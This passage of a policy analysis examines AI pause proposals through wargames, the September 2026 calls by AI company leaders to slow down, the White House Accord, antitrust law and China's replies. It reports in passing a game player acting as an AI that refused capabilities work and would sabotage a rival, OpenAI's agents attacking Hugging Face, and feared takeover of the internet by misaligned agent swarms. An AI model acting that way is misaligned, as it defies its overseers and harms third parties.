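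American elections also disrupted agreements. They took place every two turns, and when a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, other countries could no longer rely on earlier promises. Dice rolls determined the winner and players chose how the new president behaved, so this is little evidence about any particular party. But a pause lasting several years would have to continue through at least one real election.

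### Exercises that put restraint on the table

People have also played games based on the AI Futures Project's work, though the published results are mostly players' anecdotes. In one version, the American president is more competent and much more worried about AI than the organisers expect a real president to be, and leads an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. In another, the Chinese government has those qualities. A pause in such a game is therefore mostly an assumption, but players can still discover how others react to it.

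In one of these games, a stoppage occurred that the organisers had not assigned anyone to start. The person playing the leading American AI refused to help make AI more capable until people the AI trusted were running the companies, but was still willing to sabotage China's progress. One game cannot show how likely such a refusal is, but this one shows that players can introduce a possibility that a scenario about governments and executives might miss.

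The Canadian government's exercise on 26 March 2025 led to a much stronger recommendation. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the day-long workshop in Ottawa. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five futures for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control.

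One resulting recommendation is to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the risk tolerable. Scientists would define the capability levels above which a developer needs permission, and citizens would help decide how much risk to accept. This would be a coordinated pause with a condition for ending it, which is more than any of the RAND committees asked for. The report also recommends promoting widespread adoption of AI tools that people can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota caution that it does not necessarily reflect the views of every participant.

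The Ottawa setting probably made it easier for participants to agree that the world should stop. One of the five futures was a superintelligence out of human control, which few people would recommend building. The participants were also discussing the next five years, while RAND's committees had to advise a president within days, in a scenario where China was spending $200 billion to get ahead.

### Who plays, and what the rules reward

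RAND's games include real officials, but fewer than the format suggests. Smith and colleagues describe the make-up of the four groups that played Robot Insurgency.

| Run | Current or former US officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Only about a third of the players had worked in government, and most of those were in one group. Four runs are also too few to establish how often an outcome occurs. Even if each committee had a 30% chance of recommending a halt, there would be a 24% chance that none of the four would recommend one.

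Intelligence Rising has a larger sample. If 40 teams had faced the choice to delay, and each had a 10% chance of taking it, all 40 would have gone ahead only about 1.5% of the time. But this calculation assumes the games were independent, and they were not, because the same three people facilitated them and the players came from similar circles. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously.

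Such players ought to be more inclined to delay than most executives, yet none of them did. Competition may have mattered more to them than safety, or they may have just been trying to win a game. The rules gave each team its own victory conditions, and a player who deployed an unsafe AI faced no consequences outside the game. A real executive might be more cautious because everyone's lives would be at risk, or less cautious because billions of dollars would be at stake.

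Players also know roughly when a game will end, so they can cheat near the end without leaving rivals time to retaliate. In the invented prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a company gets 3 for each month that both sides comply and 4 for each month that it cheats while its rival complies. Complying for all twelve months gives it 36. If its rival needs three months to notice cheating, the company can comply for nine months and cheat for the last three, which gives it 9 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 39. Ordinary business has no such final month, so the games probably exaggerate late cheating. They would exaggerate it less if companies believed that the first to build superintelligence would win permanently, because companies would then also expect a point after which rivals could not retaliate.

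A game's results can also reflect its designers' assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments reacted slowly, but they had designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, although real progress later came closer to the game's pace. They observed that government teams had trouble inventing effective policies. In 2023 they added a set of possible policies for players to develop, but they left those games out of their analysis.

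Facilitators have a lot of influence even when they try to be fair. The three who ran Intelligence Rising helped design it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper about the results. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and would like other teams to develop and run similar games.

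Their conclusions about China show how such evidence can mislead. Players who represented the Chinese government tended to give safety a high priority. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, as long as an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. But the players were mostly from Europe and North America. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and none in China, and eight were entirely online. So the facilitators were learning how Western players imagine the Chinese government. Ruby's invented foreign ministry had the same weakness, although the games drew on the imaginations of several people.

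Investors and the public hardly appear in these games. No player can sell shares in a company that pauses, and staff and customers do not have their own teams. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed how the public might respond. Some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. These players were security specialists guessing how other people would react to a deadly attack, so their discussion provides very little evidence about how the public would respond to a pause.

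### What the games are for

Girven says the goal of RAND's games is "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, whether the players discover something they lack matters more than whether real officials would make the same choices. Smith and colleagues argue that the US government will probably make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, so it should find out beforehand which powers and information it would need.

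This defence works well for discoveries that people can check outside the game. Whether the US government can switch off a particular type of robot depends on the law and on how the robot is built, not on who played. The same is true of whether Germany can test a frontier model without the developer's help, or whether Washington has a back channel to Beijing for this purpose. Even a small, unrepresentative group can notice that such a capability or channel is missing.

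The defence does not cover claims about how people will behave, such as how often companies would cheat on an agreement. It is also less useful for forecasts such as Kokotajlo et al.'s *AI 2027*, which drew on exercises and so depended on players behaving realistically.

Games could provide better evidence about a pause if their designers tested one directly. RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly. It could also repeat Two Moonshots, offering a verified joint pause as an option to some committees but not to others. If 50% of committees recommended slowing down with the offer and 20% without it, RAND would need about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would take roughly a thousand players, and it would still leave out investors, voters and the Chinese government.

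## September 2026: AI company leaders ask to slow down and Washington answers

In the Intelligence Rising games, players who ran AI companies usually told governments that safety was important and then kept racing. On 12 September 2026, leaders of four real AI companies publicly called for slower frontier development, but none announced a halt to training. The Trump administration dismissed the idea, then seventeen days later brought the companies to the White House to sign a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits.

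### The calls of June and July

On 4 June, Anthropic ended an essay on recursive self-improvement by calling for the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Anthropic also wrote that if there were a way to verify compliance, it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". In a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional promise like this can give a rival a reason to stop. But Anthropic said only that it expected to do so, and nobody yet had a way to verify compliance.

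OpenAI had published its own proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, two days earlier. The company argued that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab or interest group. Khan (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the proposal came out a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

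The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of the month and 1,386 by 19 September. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signers asked the US government to back an international project to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Fortune found the letter careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers had the political climate in mind, since the administration had spent two months restricting new models under few published rules.

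John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and one of the signers, hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Amodei's essay and its endorsements

By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

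He thought the 2023 proposal had come too early because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He believed this research could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gained even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

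Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

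Amodei's statement that pacing does not mean halting training leaves open how much slower he wanted to go. He asked companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did set an upper limit, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Finke estimates that lead at about seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. The remaining time would have to come from an agreement with Beijing, or from Chinese developers slowing down because they had less American work to copy.

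Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. The times below are from Berkowitz's account.

| Eastern time, 12 September | Who | What they said | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published the essay | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| About 11 am | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| 12:30 pm | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | Nothing about training |
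| 7 pm | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is right, but "the details need working through" | Nothing |

Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. On Sunday he added that the company would welcome federal safety requirements and liked the idea of independent auditors. But nobody named a training run they would delay or a rate of progress they would not exceed. Even Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators watch, with no power to slow the company down.

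The endorsements came faster than almost anything in Ruby's story. They resemble its most believable part, in which Altman praises Anthropic's decision and carries on training. Executives can praise a proposal without negotiating or getting board approval. But the real executives were praising a milder proposal, which called for something from all of them.

### Washington's first answers

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI czar, responded late on Saturday night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that he posted again the next day. He said he supported slowing down if the companies' unreleased models were scary enough to justify it, but they should "stop pretending" they needed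 anyone's permission. He also pointed out that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so caution might be in their own interest.

Trump responded on Sunday 13 September, on his way home from Ireland. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He saw AI as a contest with China and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins." On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). That day he also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the fears "a hoax".

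Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive. He said on Monday that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". On Tuesday, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

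Congress was divided. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called on Sunday for "decisive action" to slow development, and other members begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Garekar found that congressional leaders agreed something should be done but had no firm plans, with elections less than seven weeks away. The loose proposals included rules against AI that might help someone make biological or nuclear weapons. Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. His was the only response that month that would have required every American developer to stop, and it goes far beyond the limit on new data centres that gains cosponsors in Ruby's story.

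Berkowitz suggests that the threat of such laws may have influenced the companies, because publicly putting safety first might help them avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, Congress's later inaction weakened one of the executives' reasons to follow through.

The White House had shown in June that it could act quickly against particular models, when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control laws because the United States has no safety law specific to AI. Those laws would have been poorly suited to slowing training, but Trump did not ask for more suitable ones.

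### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the name the administration had adopted for AI in general. Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google signed, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. The document consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

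1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the first three groups and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

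The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The AI task force that the White House had set up adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last promise is weaker, since the White House says only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their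 compliance by the same day (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The agreed dates do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The Accord takes up some of what Amodei had asked for on 12 September and omits the rest.

| Amodei's essay | The Accord |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator that each company hires |
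| Governments require this of every frontier company | Six companies volunteer |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to set standards |
| Limits on the rate of progress | None |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | None |

Trump changed his position on whether AI companies need outside checks, but not on speed. On 14 September he had thought a smart president was enough of a guardrail, and by the end of the month he was praising a document that called for auditors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies had agreed to act without new laws, as Sacks had wanted.

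The Accord is therefore a different and milder measure than the one the companies had discussed, and it hardly reverses Washington's position. It could still delay a particular model. The first layer covers training, and a company that takes the second layer seriously might stop a training run to fix a problem its monitors had found. But the company would decide how serious the problem was and how long to spend on it, and could start another run in the meantime.

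Trump brought the heads of the AI companies together within three weeks of the essay, so that part of the timetable in the LessWrong post on "the scramble" was realistic. In this case, though, some of the executives were frightened and the president was not.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Rival companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing. An agreement to delay better products can hurt customers in a similar way, because they pay the same price for an older product and no company risks losing them to a faster rival. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans comparable agreements.

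The problem was already apparent in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a five-step process for developers to stop together. Their pause would begin when a model failed a test, whereas that year's open letter called for an immediate one.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
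2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one for stopping.

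A company can take the second step alone. The legal risk is mostly in the third and fifth steps, where competitors stop and restart together. Alaga and Schuett warn that even a vote among developers on when to resume could raise antitrust concerns.

The risk also depends on who runs the scheme. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. A contract between rivals carries the most obvious risk, while a law carries very little because companies that obey an order have not made an agreement. Alaga and Schuett found the shared auditor the most promising compromise between what would be good and what was likely to happen. Each company would make its own contract with the auditor, who would tell the others when a model failed, so rivals would not need to talk to each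 other. In 2023 the two researchers thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job.

A shared auditor may offer less antitrust protection than it seems. American courts have ruled that competitors conspired illegally by coordinating through a middleman, as when Apple organised book publishers to raise e-book prices. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, also advise developers to commit independently, to share news of dangerous capabilities without mentioning plans to pause, and to avoid explicit restrictions on output that would let them profit. The last recommendation is hard to follow because a joint stop on deployment restricts output.

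Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may refuse to excuse an anticompetitive scheme even if it serves the public. The Supreme Court refused in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings and bridges safe.

By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' agreement to slow AI development was illegal and harmed paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers based their complaint on public statements. It quotes Amodei saying that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman saying that OpenAI would not wait for one.

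Companies that each slow down for their own reasons break no law, so the consumers have to prove an agreement. A public proposal that three rivals accepted on the same day helps the consumers' case. Because those acceptances were vague, the companies can say they never agreed on a rate, a date or a training run. Acceptances specific enough to reassure the public would have weakened that defense.

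The damages in a case like this may be modest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 million people subscribe and a court finds that a six-month delay made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The loss is 10 million × $2 × 6 = $120 million, which is tripled under American law to $360 million. A company the size of OpenAI could pay that, though claims from business customers could be much larger. Its lawyers would probably worry more about handing over executives' messages, or about an order forbidding the companies to coordinate at all.

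### What a waiver would change

Anthropic and its rivals could avoid most of this risk if the government exempted them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown, and that the administration called the request "moat-digging". Ferguson, who had questioned the companies' sincerity in September, is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines.

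Regulators can offer only limited protection. The FTC and the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether a plan looks lawful, but Just Security points out that this often takes months, which is too slow when cooperation is urgent. A favourable answer also would not stop consumers from suing. Congress could prevent such suits, and Lawfare suggests either safe harbours for cooperation on safety or a law modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

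With a broad enough exemption, rivals could negotiate a common schedule directly and include penalties for breaking it. Alaga and Schuett note that a company could break the schedule and pay the penalty, and they suggest tying the amount to revenue. The exemption would not require anyone to sign, so a developer that wanted to catch up could stay out, and Chinese companies would be unaffected.

Much joint safety work needs no antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller finds more room for it under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further, calling the request for an exemption a ruse and arguing that companies can hold structured safety talks without one. The Justice Department's antitrust chief had said in April that he was open to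 "creative solutions" but would crack down on unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to do together. Sharing test results or methods of containing a model does not limit what anyone sells, but agreeing to delay releases does, and lawyers are less sure that is legal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether such an agreement counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. The Accord avoids the harder case. Its signers can probably discuss auditing standards at their regular meetings without much risk, as long as they don't discuss when to train or release their next models.

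### Were the companies trying to write their own rules?

Sacks was not alone in suspecting regulatory capture. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that acting on Amodei's fears would conveniently crush his competitors. Trump's objection was almost the opposite, that the rules would ruin Anthropic rather than entrench it. He asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

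Defenders of the companies can reply that the companies would also bind themselves. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before anyone required them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei already wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI in June. Anthropic's own models would be among the first candidates for blocking.

The strength of this reply depends on the proposal, because each would affect companies differently. A government veto would probably hurt the leader first, since its models reach dangerous capabilities before anyone else's. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how a veto could hurt Anthropic. Evaluators cost a rich company little, but might burden a small one held to the same standard. A common limit on the rate of progress suits the leader best, because it slows companies trying to catch up. The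 charge of capture is therefore strongest against Amodei's second step, for which the companies also wanted the exemption.

Alaga and Schuett foresaw a version of this problem, in which a developer that was ahead might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would have to take part in the deception and anyone on them could expose it.

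The endorsements are some evidence that the call to slow down was not a scheme to help Anthropic alone, because Musk and Hassabis had no reason to support one. But endorsing the call required no sacrifice, and all four companies might gain from rules that kept out start-ups.

Sacks proposed a test of his own when he dared the companies to slow down alone. It is a poor one, because a sincere company might refuse too, if it thought that less careful rivals would overtake it. Suppose that 90% of sincere companies would refuse and 95% of self-serving ones. Someone who began with even odds should move only to 51% in favour of self-interest after a refusal:

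0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Accepting the dare would be more informative, and Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay went part of the way.

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting companies decide the pace and design their own oversight, whatever their motives. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires those supervisors and can fine banks heavily. He also asks who would pay evaluators at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn much less than the Anthropic staff beside them will eventually apply to join them, he argues, while the money to match those salaries will come from funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He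 would rather have the FTC enforce existing law more aggressively, as its former chair Lina Khan has suggested.

Karpf is a little unfair to the essay, since Amodei did ask governments to make evaluators compulsory. OpenAI had also written in June that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". Washington declined to do so, which left an arrangement close to the one Karpf had warned about on 17 September. The companies that signed the Accord choose and hire their own auditors, and nobody can fine them for ignoring the results.

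## How China and other governments answered

The White House Accord left out the last part of Amodei's plan, in which democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments such as China's. Beijing had already responded to the plan on 14 September, two days after the essay came out. A newspaper called the plan a Cold War tactic, and some headlines that day attributed the phrase to Beijing, but the foreign ministry's response was milder.

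### Who said what in Beijing

*外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026) records an exchange between a reporter and the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, at his regular briefing. The reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower frontier development, and that Amodei thought a Chinese lead would put American national security at risk. Guo replied that everyone should promote AI that is open, inclusive and good for all. He said that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance and served nobody's interest. He did not mention slowing down, chips or the Cold War.

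Xinhua's English version, in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), uses "fear-mongering" where Guo spoke of threat narratives. English readers will probably take that to mean exaggerating the dangers of AI, but the Chinese phrase could just as well mean portraying China as a threat, which was half of what the reporter had asked about.

The "Cold War playbook" charge comes from a 13 September editorial in the Global Times, a state-run tabloid whose editorials do not commit the government to anything. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said Amodei's real aim was to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

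Some reports also described a response from the commerce ministry, but at least one seems to have mistaken an old statement for a new one. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry had said almost exactly that on 9 September, three days before the essay existed. It was answering an American accusation about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

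| Date | Who | In answer to | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce ministry | American accusations of distillation | Washington wants technological hegemony, but China will talk on equal terms |
| 13 September | Global Times editorial | Amodei's essay | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry | A question about the essay | Threat narratives and confrontation harm global governance |
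| 15 September | Foreign ministry | A request to say more | The world needs timely measures against loss of control |

On 15 September a reporter asked Guo for the ministry's view of the slowdown and of the risk that AI might help someone make biological weapons. Shao and Wu (2026), in *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义*, report a longer and calmer reply. Guo said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures that prevent loss of control. He doubted that individual countries or companies could find an effective solution alone, and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. This was his second chance to reject a slowdown, and he neither rejected nor accepted it.

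### What Beijing was rejecting

Amodei had called for both a slowdown and tougher restrictions on China. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and the remote use of data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

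Amodei sees the two requests as connected because a longer lead over China would give democracies more room to slow down. From Beijing's point of view, he was asking for China to fall further behind so that American companies could be careful. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that the essay was contradictory because it called for both cooperating with China and containing it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

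The Chinese complaints of September were mostly about these restrictions. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts argue that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. The experts object equally to both camps, so they are not objecting to the slowdown in particular.

Clearer opposition to slowing down came at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should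 set the pace, not a handful of chief executives. Lifting chip controls would not answer either argument, because neither depends on them.

Both men did leave room for stopping particular systems. Gao would restrict AI that can exceed its original design or change its own objectives, which is roughly the kind Amodei fears. Gong wanted to treat AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate. Aviation regulators sometimes ground aircraft abruptly. In March 2019 China became the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, one day after the aircraft's second fatal crash. The equivalent for AI would be to halt one model after it had shown a fault, much like the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, rather than to slow every developer in advance.

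The foreign ministry objected to confrontation and avoided the question of speed, state media attacked the controls, and two advisers rejected a general slowdown. Faisal combines some of these responses, writing that the foreign ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy. The claim about supremacy is closer to what the Global Times and the commerce ministry said than to anything Guo said.

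### Chinese voices for restraint

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who moderated the Hong Kong panel, was more cautious than Gao and Gong. He warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. Some Chinese scientists had already gone further. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in stating that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

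President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate, so its examples favour that view. Ng and Chan report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that Xi also criticised American restrictions on sharing technology.

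Chinese standards experts have written about the danger in more detail. National Technical Committee 260, a government-backed body, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on the day of Guo's first reply. The committee has issued a new version every year since 2024, so the timing was probably a coincidence. The framework describes AI as starting to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress escape human control. But it still makes promoting innovation the "first priority". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in the previous version.

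Companies don't have to obey the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it guidance, though he expects regulators to judge companies against it.

### The talks with Washington

Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI before Amodei wrote his essay. On 9 September, the commerce ministry mentioned the agreement in the same statement in which it accused Washington of seeking hegemony. The talks that followed would probably have taken place anyway, so they are weak evidence of how governments respond to a call for a slowdown.

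Beijing had seemed to set a demanding condition for talks. On 30 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which often signals official thinking, wrote that the United States must prove its own companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the post made this a condition for any "substantive" discussion. Three weeks later the two sides talked, although Washington had adopted no such rules. Either the condition was a bargaining position or Beijing did not consider the first conversation substantive.

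That conversation took place during trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) announced it on 21 September, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry described it as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts and a new investment council. Using existing meetings made it easy to start quickly, but trade negotiators may come to treat safety as something to bargain over, as they do tariffs.

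Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games had wished that a channel like this had been in place before their simulated crisis began.

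A few days later the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told Newsweek that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". In the account reposted in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), he did not say what the brakes would be and spent much of the interview defending open models. He pointed out that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to stop them. Amodei had taken the same attack as a reason to slow down.

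Reports seem to differ on whether the November round had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as due. Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 5 December.

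### Three explanations of China's position

One explanation is that China's leaders are not very afraid of losing control of AI and mainly want access to chips. Kwa suggested this when he criticised Ruby's story, and Gao's remarks are consistent with it. Xi's speech and the safety framework fit this explanation less well, because both treat loss of control as a real possibility. But a speech is easy to make, and the framework is not binding.

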